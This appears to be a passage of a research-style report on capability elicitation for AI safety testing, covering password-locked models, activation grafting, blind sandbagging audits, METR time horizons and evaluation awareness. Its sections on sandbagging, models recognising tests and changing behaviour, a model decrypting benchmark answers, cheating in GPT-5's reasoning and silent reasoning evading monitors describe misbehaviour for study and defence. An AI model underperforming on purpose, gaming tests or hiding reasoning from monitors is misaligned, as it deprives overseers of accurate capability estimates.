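If a model succeeds only after fine-tuning, it may have had the ability all along or it may have just learned it. The difference matters because a latent ability might need only a few examples and very little money to bring out. A missing one has to be taught, which can take data that few people have. A first test can't tell them apart, since a model may score zero in either case. (Models trained to conceal an ability, such as those in *The Elicitation Game*, raise a separate problem.)

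One approach is to train only a small part of the model. Donoway and colleagues did this in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), choosing the weights at random and comparing the result with full fine-tuning. Training between 10 and 100 weights recovered up to half of the performance difference between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A hundred weights out of billions can hold very little new knowledge, so training them more likely gives the model access to something it already had.

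In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) adjusted Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion weights, by training just 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Its average score on six maths tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% after full fine-tuning, so the 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the gain. They used reinforcement learning, which tells the model only whether an answer is right. Supervised training, in which the model copies worked solutions, needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, which would fit the idea that the ability was already there. If so, other models may respond less, and Meta's Llama models did need larger changes.

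Few trained weights don't mean little training data, since Morris and colleagues used thousands of problems. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 study, looks at the data. It finds that a single example can sometimes unlock a large share of a model's best performance, and that revealing an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one. It measures this information by excess description length (EDL), which Donoway and colleagues define as

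$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - nL$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on example $i$ just before it trains on that example, and $L$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. EDL adds up, across the training examples, how much worse the model predicted during training than it does at the end.

Suppose that two models start with a loss of 2 bits per example, train on 100 examples, and finish with a loss of 0.2. One of them drops to 0.2 after three examples, and the other improves steadily until the last:

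$$3 \times (2 - 0.2) = 5.4 \text{ bits}, \qquad 100 \times \frac{2 - 0.2}{2} = 90 \text{ bits}$$

The two models have identical first and last scores, but the second absorbed almost 17 times as much information. The quick drop suggests an ability that was already there, but it could also mean that the model merely learned how to format its answers. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

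Another clue is whether a gain carries over to other tests. In *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small extra network to amplify some of the internal signals of seven open models, without changing the models' weights. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, rose by between 1.1 and 6.9 points. The network usually helped less on tests it hadn't been trained on, and it lowered the smallest model's score on the GSM8K word problems by 2.3 points. At least part of the gain was therefore specific to MMLU-Pro.

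For a safety decision, the effort needed to get an ability out of a model matters more than where the ability came from. If an attacker can teach a model a skill with public data and a few thousand dollars, a developer should count that skill as within reach, even though the model didn't have it before. EDL helps estimate this effort, but measuring it requires training examples of the dangerous task. Those examples are scarce, which also limits forecasts based on fine-tuning.

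### From an estimated gap to a decision

AISI's figures show how a gap can change what a company should do. In the earlier example, a company considers a 40-hour time horizon dangerous, tests every six months, and needs two months to add safeguards. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, it should set its alarm threshold at about nine hours. Suppose it tests a new model on hacking tasks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and measures a horizon of 2 hours, so the model passes easily.

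If AISI's sevenfold gap applies to this model, its horizon with 50 million tokens is 14 hours, well above the alarm. The low-budget test has also made the danger look further away than it is. If $D$ is the doubling time and $g$ is the factor by which better elicitation raises the horizon, the error in months is

$$D \log_2 g = 3.6 \times \log_2 7 \approx 10$$

The model line would take almost 16 months to get from 2 hours to 40 hours. It would take about five and a half months if it started from 14 hours, so it could cross the threshold before the next scheduled test. The company should start its slower tests and its work on safeguards now, and test again sooner than planned.

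The company doesn't need to know the exact gap to make this decision, because any gap larger than about 4.5 times would set off the alarm ($2 \times 4.5 = 9$). A few runs at the higher budget would probably show whether the gap is larger than that. The example combines METR's doubling time for software with AISI's horizons for hacking, so a real company would need both numbers for the ability it is worried about.

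### How much effort is enough

Users can keep trying to get more out of a model after testers stop. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* compares the labour and skills of the two groups. If testers have put in at least as much skilled work as the people who might misuse a model, those people are unlikely to get much more out of it. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic similarly asked testers to match the effort they expected from an adversary.

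OpenAI's experiments offer some support for stopping there. Its staff used reinforcement learning methods that few attackers have, and the other techniques they tried on hacking added very little. But Wallace and colleagues list several possible shortcomings in their work. Their training sets were small and had no real-world examples of previously unknown software flaws. Their scaffolds were simple, although published work had found that more elaborate ones helped. They also didn't put back the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. METR adds that OpenAI's assumptions excluded better-funded groups, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own purposes and then releases the new weights.

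Users may also use more tokens than testers did. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If success rises evenly with each doubling, that is about 5.4 points per doubling. If a company set its danger line at 40%, a tester who stopped at 50 million tokens would report a ten-point margin. At the same rate of improvement, a user could reach 40% with about 180 million tokens, or roughly $36 per attempt at the average cost AISI reported. The gains might level off before then, but testers would have to run the longer test to find out.

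AISI is working on a stopping rule of this kind. The rule treats a model's score as a minimum for as long as a larger budget lets the model solve harder tasks. This is better than a fixed number of hours or tokens because it adapts to each model. It would still not have helped anyone testing GPT-3 in early 2020, because nobody had yet thought of the prompting method they needed.

New elicitation methods will keep appearing after a model's release, and Open Philanthropy lists as an open question which of them should prompt developers to retest an old model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can repeat its tests and add safeguards if the results are more concerning. OpenAI can't add safeguards to the copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded, so its safety margin at release had to allow for methods that didn't exist yet.

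## Whether a model can hide an ability from its testers

The elicitation gaps described so far came from flaws in the testing, such as a weak prompt, a low token cap or missing software. A model could also score low because its training has made it perform below its ability on tests. Researchers call this sandbagging, whether or not the model is scheming. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by AISI, lists several ways it could arise. A model might underperform for strategic reasons. A developer might try to remove a dangerous ability but only hide it, or train a model to stop refusing openly and get one that complies badly instead. A dishonest developer could also deliberately train a model to underperform on tests, much as Volkswagen rigged its cars to pass emissions tests.

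Sandbagging is hard to study in an ordinary model because nobody knows what the model would have scored without it. Researchers therefore hide an ability in a model themselves and test whether anyone can recover it.

### An ability behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, start with a strong model and a much weaker one. They collect both models' answers to the same kinds of question and train the strong model on a mixture of the two:

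$$D = \{(x,\ \text{weak answer})\} \cup \{(\text{password} + x + \text{password},\ \text{strong answer})\}$$

Researchers can train a model to answer like a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. Because they know the password, they can measure the model's true ability, then test how much of it an elicitation method recovers without the password.

Greenblatt and colleagues count an ability only if a reasonable prompt can bring it out. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the ability itself. If the test is translating French words, "imitate a professional translator" is a reasonable prompt, but one that includes a French dictionary isn't. A password-locked model is designed to have a reasonable prompt, one that contains the password, but only the researchers know the password.

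The researchers locked models with about 7 billion weights on programming, competition maths, explaining mistakes in code, and the MMLU exam questions. Then they fine-tuned the locked models on good answers. When answers were long, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, possibly because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise. Training on one subject also unlocked other subjects, even those locked with a different password, but it worked poorly if the examples came from a subject that had never been locked.

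The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a mediocre model, the locked model ended up better than that model but often far below its own true level, however many examples it saw. A low score after such training is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for weapons and hacking abilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude.

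Testers without good examples can use reinforcement learning if they can at least recognise a right answer. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems, the researchers trained it on the 64 best attempts, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden programming ability. It did much worse on maths when the model was imitating a weak model that hardly ever solved a problem. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the chance that a round of 640 contains any success is

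$$1 - 0.9999^{640} \approx 6\%$$

In most rounds, the model would have no correct answer to learn from.

One worry about these results is that fine-tuning may hide what a model learned earlier only superficially. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models to apply simple functions to strings of four digits. They locked some models after training and others from the start. Those locked from the start could still be unlocked, but this took two to four times as many examples.

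### Why editing activations seemed to fail

Fine-tuning changes the weights of the model under test, which makes it harder to tell which abilities it had before. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and instead edits the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes for every token as the model runs. Researchers usually find the direction in which activations differ between two conditions, such as honest and dishonest answers, and shift the activations along it.

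Hofstätter and colleagues compared steering with other methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They used password-locked models and a lock that is harder to break, called circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's activations whenever the password is missing. Prompting could recover some hidden abilities, only fine-tuning worked on programming, and steering failed, according to a summary of their results in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026). Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning wherever possible.

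Le and colleagues suspected that the problem was the pushing. Their own method, reference grafting, replaces the activation's position along the direction with a fixed value:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v + t\,v$$

Here $h$ is the activation, and $v$ is a direction of length 1 that points from the locked average to the unlocked average. $h \cdot v$ is the activation's position along that direction. Subtracting it removes that position, and $t$ is the unlocked model's typical position.

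In one small model, the locked position was −28 and the unlocked position was +68. As the position moved gradually from locked to unlocked, accuracy barely changed at first, then rose steeply about 61% of the way along, near 31. A shift that stops short of this point, such as setting the position to zero, leaves the model locked. In the largest model, zeroing recovered 6% of the difference between locked and honest scores, while grafting recovered 94%.

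Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, grafting recovered 94% to 101% of that difference on multiple-choice science questions, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. A figure above 100% means the treated model scored slightly higher than the honest one. Adding random noise to the weights, a method earlier researchers had proposed, recovered at most 3%.

Grafting also worked on two of the locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, recovering 99% and 94%, but recovered only 44% on a third. On programming, it recovered nearly everything in three models specialised for code and 39% in a general one.

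Grafting failed on Le and colleagues' own circuit-broken model, leaving the score slightly worse than before, and fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. On a released model of the same kind, grafting seemed to recover 89% when only the model's choice of answer letter was scored. When the model had to write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the recovery was 35% counting only coherent answers. The ability was still present, since the password restored it.

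A more practical limitation is that grafting needs a sample of the model behaving honestly. Le and colleagues got theirs by using the password, which a real auditor wouldn't have. Two to five pairs of locked and unlocked activations were enough, and they didn't have to come from the dangerous subject. A direction found with school science questions recovered about 90% of the hidden score on hazardous biology. But a version that didn't use the password recovered only about 28%. The sample also has to come from the same kind of lock. A direction taken from a model prompted to answer wrongly recovered almost nothing in a model trained to answer wrongly.

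### Forty correct answers instead of a password

The same three researchers dealt with the missing password in a second paper. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *Activation Flow*, start from a few questions with known answers and look for one list of numbers, $x$, to add to the model's activations at a single layer. The right $x$ makes the model prefer the correct answer to every question at once. They find it in small steps, each of which satisfies

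$$J(x)\,\dot{x} = \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the required change in the scores of the candidate answers, $J$ describes how those scores respond to small changes in $x$, and $\dot{x}$ is the direction of the next step. They then use the result to set up a graft.

With 40 questions and four candidate answers each, there are 160 conditions. In one of the models Tan and colleagues used, $x$ has 3,584 numbers, so a huge range of solutions would meet all 160 conditions. Most of these solutions don't help on new questions. When Tan and colleagues met every condition exactly, the models got 92% of the 40 questions right but only 61% of new ones, which is memorisation. When they moved only along the five directions with the strongest effect on the answers, the figures were 84% and 85%.

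Activation Flow was tested on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, each locked once by a prompt and once by training. With 40 labelled questions, it raised mean accuracy on a science quiz from 0.05 to 0.85. Fine-tuning on the same questions reached 0.88 but adjusted about 3,000 times as many numbers, and the same models without locks scored 0.92. Results varied by lock. On one, Activation Flow reached 0.69 and fine-tuning 0.88. On another, Activation Flow reached 0.72, while a graft made from real unlocked activations scored 0.02.

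Any tester who looked at the raw scores would have known that something was wrong, however. A competent sandbagger would score like a weaker model that is trying its best, but getting only 5% on four-option questions takes knowledge of the right answers, in order to avoid them. Guessing would produce a score that low on 100 questions less than once in a million tries. The eleven models in the grafting experiment had the same flaw. Each model's honest and locked scores differed by at least 0.77, so the locked score can't have been above 0.23.

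### A blind exercise with five models

Taylor and colleagues built sandbaggers of that more competent kind and tested whether people could identify them blind. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two sandbaggers and three honest ones, and gave some of the honest models odd habits as distractions. A blue team of similar size had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests. To count as correct, it had to put at least 90% probability on sandbagging for a sandbagger and at most 50% for an honest model.

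For the first 160 hours of work, the blue team could read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. For the next 80 hours, it could also train the models.

| Model | What the red team had made | Probability of sandbagging, before training was allowed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests, imitating a much smaller model | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
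| Baobab | Honest, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one of the five models correctly before it could train them, and two afterwards. Calling all five honest would have got three right but missed both sandbaggers. In its first report, the team said it was confident that only Cedar was fit for release. The scoring rules probably pushed the team towards extreme probabilities, but they don't explain why it ranked Cedar as the most trustworthy.

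Honest models make many strange mistakes, and the blue team had no good way to tell these from deliberate ones. An automated reader flagged Baobab partly because its score on a science test, 49.9%, was so close to half. Yew looked suspicious because it kept repeating commands that had already failed. It was an 8-billion-weight model with extra layers that did nothing, and the testers expected better performance from a model of its apparent size. Prompting didn't help, because it raised some honest models' scores more than Cedar's.

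A detector trained to recognise dishonesty in a model's activations did better, and its readings for Cedar were clearly raised. But it also responded to Baobab's double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust it enough to rely on it.

### Getting the score without catching the sandbagger

Training raised Cedar's scores sharply, above even those it reached with the password. The blue team took one transcript of a stronger model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus, solving a task correctly, then trained Cedar on it many times over and kept the best-scoring version. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak, and learned only after the game that it would have raised Oak's scores on the hacking exercises by about 35 points.

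A gain after training is poor evidence that a model was hiding an ability. Baobab, which was honest, gained 10 points on the science test. Oak gained far more than the 13 points that its password unlocked, so training had added ability beyond what the lock hid. On noughts and crosses, nearly every model reached close to 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the winning moves.

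For a safety decision, the source of a gain in score matters less than how easily an example produced it, so the higher score is the one to compare with the capability threshold. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train on examples of the test itself without waiting until they can detect sandbagging.

The example does have to come from the right task. Training on other tasks unlocked Cedar, which sandbagged on almost every task, but did not unlock Oak. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that unlocking one subject also unlocked others, but they had locked those subjects together. If a model underperforms only on biological weapons, testers again have too few safe examples to train on. The blue team could also take its example from a stronger model, which a company testing the strongest model in the world can't do.

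### How far a planted lock resembles a real one

Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that ten locked or honest models (five here and five in an easier trial game) and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate. It is also unclear whether real sandbagging would be easier or harder to deal with.

Planted locks probably open more easily than real ones would. Researchers usually add them at the end of training, and tiny models locked from the start took longer to unlock. The hidden behaviour is also unusually easy to bring out, because Greenblatt and colleagues had specially trained the strong model on each task. The weak answers were attempts to copy the strong ones, so reinforcement learning always had something to improve on, whereas a real model might never seriously attempt the task. In the worst case, a model with its own reasons for scoring low might adapt to the training meant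 to unlock it, which password-locked models don't do.

In other ways, the planted versions may be unrealistically hard to detect. The red team trained its sandbaggers directly to give worse answers, so their reasoning contained no decision to underperform that the blue team could read. A model that works out for itself that a low score would be useful may well write this down while reasoning. The red team also chose the models, tests and distracting habits to beat the blue team, whereas nobody designs accidents of training to evade detection.

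Le and colleagues came closest to a natural case, though they still deliberately trained the model to fail. They used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation, without showing the model which wrong answers to give. The model scored 85% normally and 4% when it saw such a cue, including cues absent from its training. Grafting recovered 99% of the difference. But when they trained models to write free-form answers, grafting failed in three of four runs.

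GPT-3 had a hidden ability to do step-by-step arithmetic, and eight worked examples in the prompt brought much of it out. That is mildly encouraging, although nothing in GPT-3's training had suppressed the ability. The experiments give testers good reason to fine-tune whenever they have a correct answer to the exact task. They give much less reason to trust a low score when no such answer exists, or when the suppression works more like circuit-breaking than like a password.

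### Reading GPT-5's reasoning

If a model that was deliberately hiding an ability would reason about doing so, testers can look for that reasoning. METR did this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in the summer of 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI system reviewed the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote during the tests, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" added to METR's confidence that the results weren't misleading. Outside testers can review a model's reasoning only if the company gives them access to it.

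The review also caught many cases of cheating, which raises scores instead of lowering them. A tester who reads the model's reasoning can discount successes that came from cheating as well as look for suspicious failures.

If nothing in a model's written reasoning looks suspicious, that is informative only if the model would have needed to write the incriminating part down. METR tested this with questions that models could answer only by using a clue. When a model had to reason in writing to use the clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that it had done so. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, similarly finds that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor, and that the strongest models tested were generally but not perfectly monitorable.

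This makes the method better suited to long tasks than to short questions. A model can deliberately choose a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question with almost no thought. To fail a day's worth of software work convincingly, it would have to keep up a plausible series of mistakes, which it would probably need to plan.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that underperforms only on tests has to be able to tell that it is taking one. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it has become common. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recalls first seeing it arise spontaneously in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which remarked in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases that it might be in a test. The forum overview *where we are on evaluation awareness* puts the rate at 10% to 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in audits of its behaviour. It adds that researchers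 who examined Mythos's activations found that the model sometimes recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without mentioning this in its reasoning. Counting a model's remarks about being tested therefore gives only a minimum estimate of how often it recognises a test.

OpenAI and Apollo Research reported in March 2026 that o3 and later models had come to reason more about the test situation during reinforcement learning meant to improve their capabilities. Developers don't seem to be training for this deliberately. If the finding holds, the models whose scores matter most will also be the most likely to recognise the test.

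Recognising a test can raise a model's score as well as lower it. During BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes looked for the benchmark's answers and tried to decrypt its data. A high score obtained that way would overstate the model's research ability, although decrypting the answers is also a capability.

The most useful evidence on how awareness of being tested affects models' behavior comes from OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they think someone is watching. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what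 the evaluation was for raised its success rate substantially if the description was correct and lowered it if the description was wrong. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

These were tests of judgement, so they don't show how awareness affects a hacking or biology score. But a model could easily make the same mistake on those tests. A model that takes a chemistry test for a test of caution may give a vague answer to a question it could have answered well, and the tester would record a lack of knowledge. Stating the purpose correctly in the prompt is easy and would remove some of this error, but it could also prompt a refusal, which is one more reason to use a helpful-only version.

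*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often two Anthropic models took a forbidden shortcut in an artificial task. Adding one line that told the model the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut the rate from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The line also revealed what the benchmark measures, so the larger drop may be another effect of knowing a test's purpose and need not contradict OpenAI's result. peralice did the work in a couple of days, on a single task, and calls the results very tentative, but the size of the drop suggests that testers can no longer treat such wording as a minor detail.

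One response is to make tests look like ordinary use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes taking real conversations from a recent product, with identifying details removed, and having a new model continue them before its release. This gives the model fewer reasons to suspect a test, and it may reveal misbehaviour that nobody thought to test for. It is less suited to finding the limits of a dangerous ability, because very few customers make requests that would test those limits, such as asking for help with the hardest steps of a cyberattack.

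### When models need to write less down

In its check on GPT-5, METR assumed that difficult reasoning had to appear in the text. That assumption was fair in 2025 but is weaker now. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

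AISI gave models maths problems without letting them write out any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a student who is good at competition maths about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed problems that would take the same student about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and being able to do maths silently isn't evidence that a model is hiding anything. But deciding to get a question wrong is much easier than solving a 40-minute maths problem, so if a model like this underperformed on purpose, its written reasoning might not show it.

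A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that testers think there is a chance $q$ that a model is sandbagging, and that reading its reasoning would reveal this with probability $c$. If the review finds nothing, and if it never accuses an honest model, the remaining chance is

$$\frac{q(1-c)}{q(1-c) + (1-q)}$$

With $q = 5\%$ and $c = 90\%$, a clean review lowers the chance that the model is hiding an ability to about 0.5%. If $c$ is only 50%, the chance after a clean review is about 2.6%, roughly five times as high. Nobody has measured $c$ for natural sandbagging. The blind exercise can't provide that measurement because its sandbagging models learned to underperform without writing out any reasoning that reviewers could read.

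Later models can do more without writing out their reasoning, but that doesn't make METR's conclusion about GPT-5 wrong. It does give a company that wants to rely on a late-2026 model's low score more reason to fine-tune the model on correct answers and test it again, since that check doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself. Where there are no correct answers to train on, reading the model's reasoning may be the main check left, and it is becoming less reliable.

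## When models outgrow the tests

In 2026, the strongest models often passed nearly every task in a test, so evaluators couldn't tell where the models' abilities ended. Researchers call such a test saturated. METR's time horizon is a well-documented case because METR publishes a range of uncertainty with each estimate.

### How METR turns people's times into a score

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on tasks from two collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and on 66 new, shorter tasks. METR later enlarged the suite. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) count 228 tasks in 79 families of related problems. People and models get the same instructions, and a program scores the result.

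METR hires skilled professionals and usually collects about four attempts per task. It discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as $\sqrt{1 \times 4} = 2$ hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few valid successes and used an expert's figure instead. Someone who already knows the project would probably be faster, so METR compares its human testers to new employees or freelancers.

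A model then tries each task about six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. If $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

With $h$ at 8 hours and $\beta$ at 1, the model completes 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

These percentages are averages over uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same unevenness across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs on a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. Six runs of one task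 therefore give much less information than single runs of six tasks. The precision of a horizon depends mostly on how many tasks of the right length METR has.

### Why the estimate loosens near the top

Suppose that the longest tasks in a suite are 12 tasks of 16 hours each, and that $\beta$ is known to be 1. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon implied by a model's success rate $p$ on those 12 tasks alone:

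$$h = 16 \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Tasks passed, out of 12 | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| 6 | 16 hours |
| 7 | 22 hours |
| 9 | 48 hours |
| 10 | 80 hours |
| 11 | 176 hours |
| 12 | No upper limit |

The seventh success adds about 6 hours to the estimate, and the eleventh adds 96. The estimate also depends on the curve's steepness, $\beta$, which METR has to infer from the same few failures. If $\beta$ were 0.7, nine successes would imply 77 hours instead of 48. METR (2026) found that its software had been fitting the curve with an unintended penalty term, and corrected its published horizons in March.

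METR's real estimates are steadier than this example because shorter tasks also help determine the curve, but they still show the pattern. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, it estimated about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The intervals extend furthest upwards, the direction that matters for safety.

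In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a METR employee, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. The suite has few very long tasks, and the human completion times for those tasks are more often guesses. An earlier critique, *How to game the METR plot*, counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that determined the result at the time, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's time horizon. A company could get those successes by training on similar machine-learning and security problems.

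### Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more

METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to its public chart on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The top of that interval is about 6.5 times the bottom, which is almost ten months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. In the earlier example, a company considers 40 hours dangerous and sets its alarm at nine hours. An estimate of at least 16 hours would set off the alarm, but the company would then need to know how close the model was to 40 hours, and the interval extends well past 40 hours.

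One outside analysis, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, argues that the model's true time horizon is probably above 40 hours. Anthropic had reported that the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would each take an expert more than 40 hours. This is good evidence that the model can do some work of this length, but two successes out of three are compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

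### Harder tasks, and work that needs judgement

METR then built harder tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually do at least as well as the skilled people METR tested.

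The 27 hours measured in November is lower than May's result of 16 hours or more would suggest, but the two results don't contradict each other. At METR's pace, 16 hours would have grown to about 55 by late November, while the bottom of the Mythos Preview interval, 8.5 hours, would have grown to about 29. The new tasks may also be harder than old ones of the same length. In January, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, and by March thought it much too low. The November figure is close to that forecast, though it comes from different tasks.

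Models did worse where the task needed judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are improving at evaluation design, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar", though that bar is apparently lower than the one METR's staff would use. If models could write good evaluations, saturation would be a much smaller problem.

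Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the difference, since it works best on tasks with checkable answers. Progress on tasks without them is also hard to measure, because staff have to grade each piece of work. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on these tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Models have also not yet outgrown tests of ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to calculate that the time horizons at 80% reliability extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI's models achieve on real internal work, and 41 times as long as those Google's models achieve.

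METR has long said that its tasks are tidier than real jobs. The agents it tests do worse on messier tasks, and they succeed substantially less often when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Part of Naam's ratio may also come from the extrapolation, which estimates horizons from models' ECI scores instead of measuring them. Still, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the extrapolations predict.

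How much this matters depends on the threat. METR's checkable tasks are a reasonable guide to a model's hacking ability, because success at hacking is also easy to check. They are a poorer guide to whether a model could run a research programme, because that requires deciding which experiments are worth doing.

### What an hour on the scale means

A tenfold increase in time horizon may not represent the same improvement everywhere on METR's chart, even though it looks the same. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for models and compared that with how long it took people. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship between human time and difficulty to curve, their method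 predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's on all 12 of their measures. The improvement came mostly from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

The flat stretch is far below the level of today's best models, but another could lie above it. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than about 30 hours must keep getting harder at the same rate. If difficulty hardly rises between 40 hours and 400, a small improvement could let a model handle tasks across that whole range, and a safety buffer based on steady doubling would be much too small.

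Capability scales can rank models correctly without showing how far apart they are in anything people care about. A point on ECI, for example, has no meaning outside the index. METR's scale gets such a meaning from human time, provided that the time a task takes people predicts how hard it is for models. It does for software, but Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies that found only a weak link elsewhere, one on understanding video and the other on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A developer therefore can't assume that a time horizon for laboratory biology would mean anything.

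The trend has held up better than the individual estimates. When METR (2026) revised its suite in January, the doubling time over 2019 to 2025 stayed at 196 days. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for failed human attempts and uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

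The horizons themselves moved much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because a task that some people fail is harder than it appears from the times of successful attempts alone. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of nine hours could be anything from about 4 to 21 hours. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might change the trend itself, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias.

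A company can therefore rely on the doubling time when deciding how large a buffer to leave, but it has much less reason to trust a test result that puts its model just below the alarm threshold.

### The cost of longer tests

More long tasks would narrow the intervals, but someone has to do each task first. Two human attempts at each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take

$$2 \times 50 \times 32 = 3{,}200 \text{ hours}$$

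At $300 an hour, that is close to a million dollars. Failed attempts would add to the cost, since METR can use only the times from successful ones.

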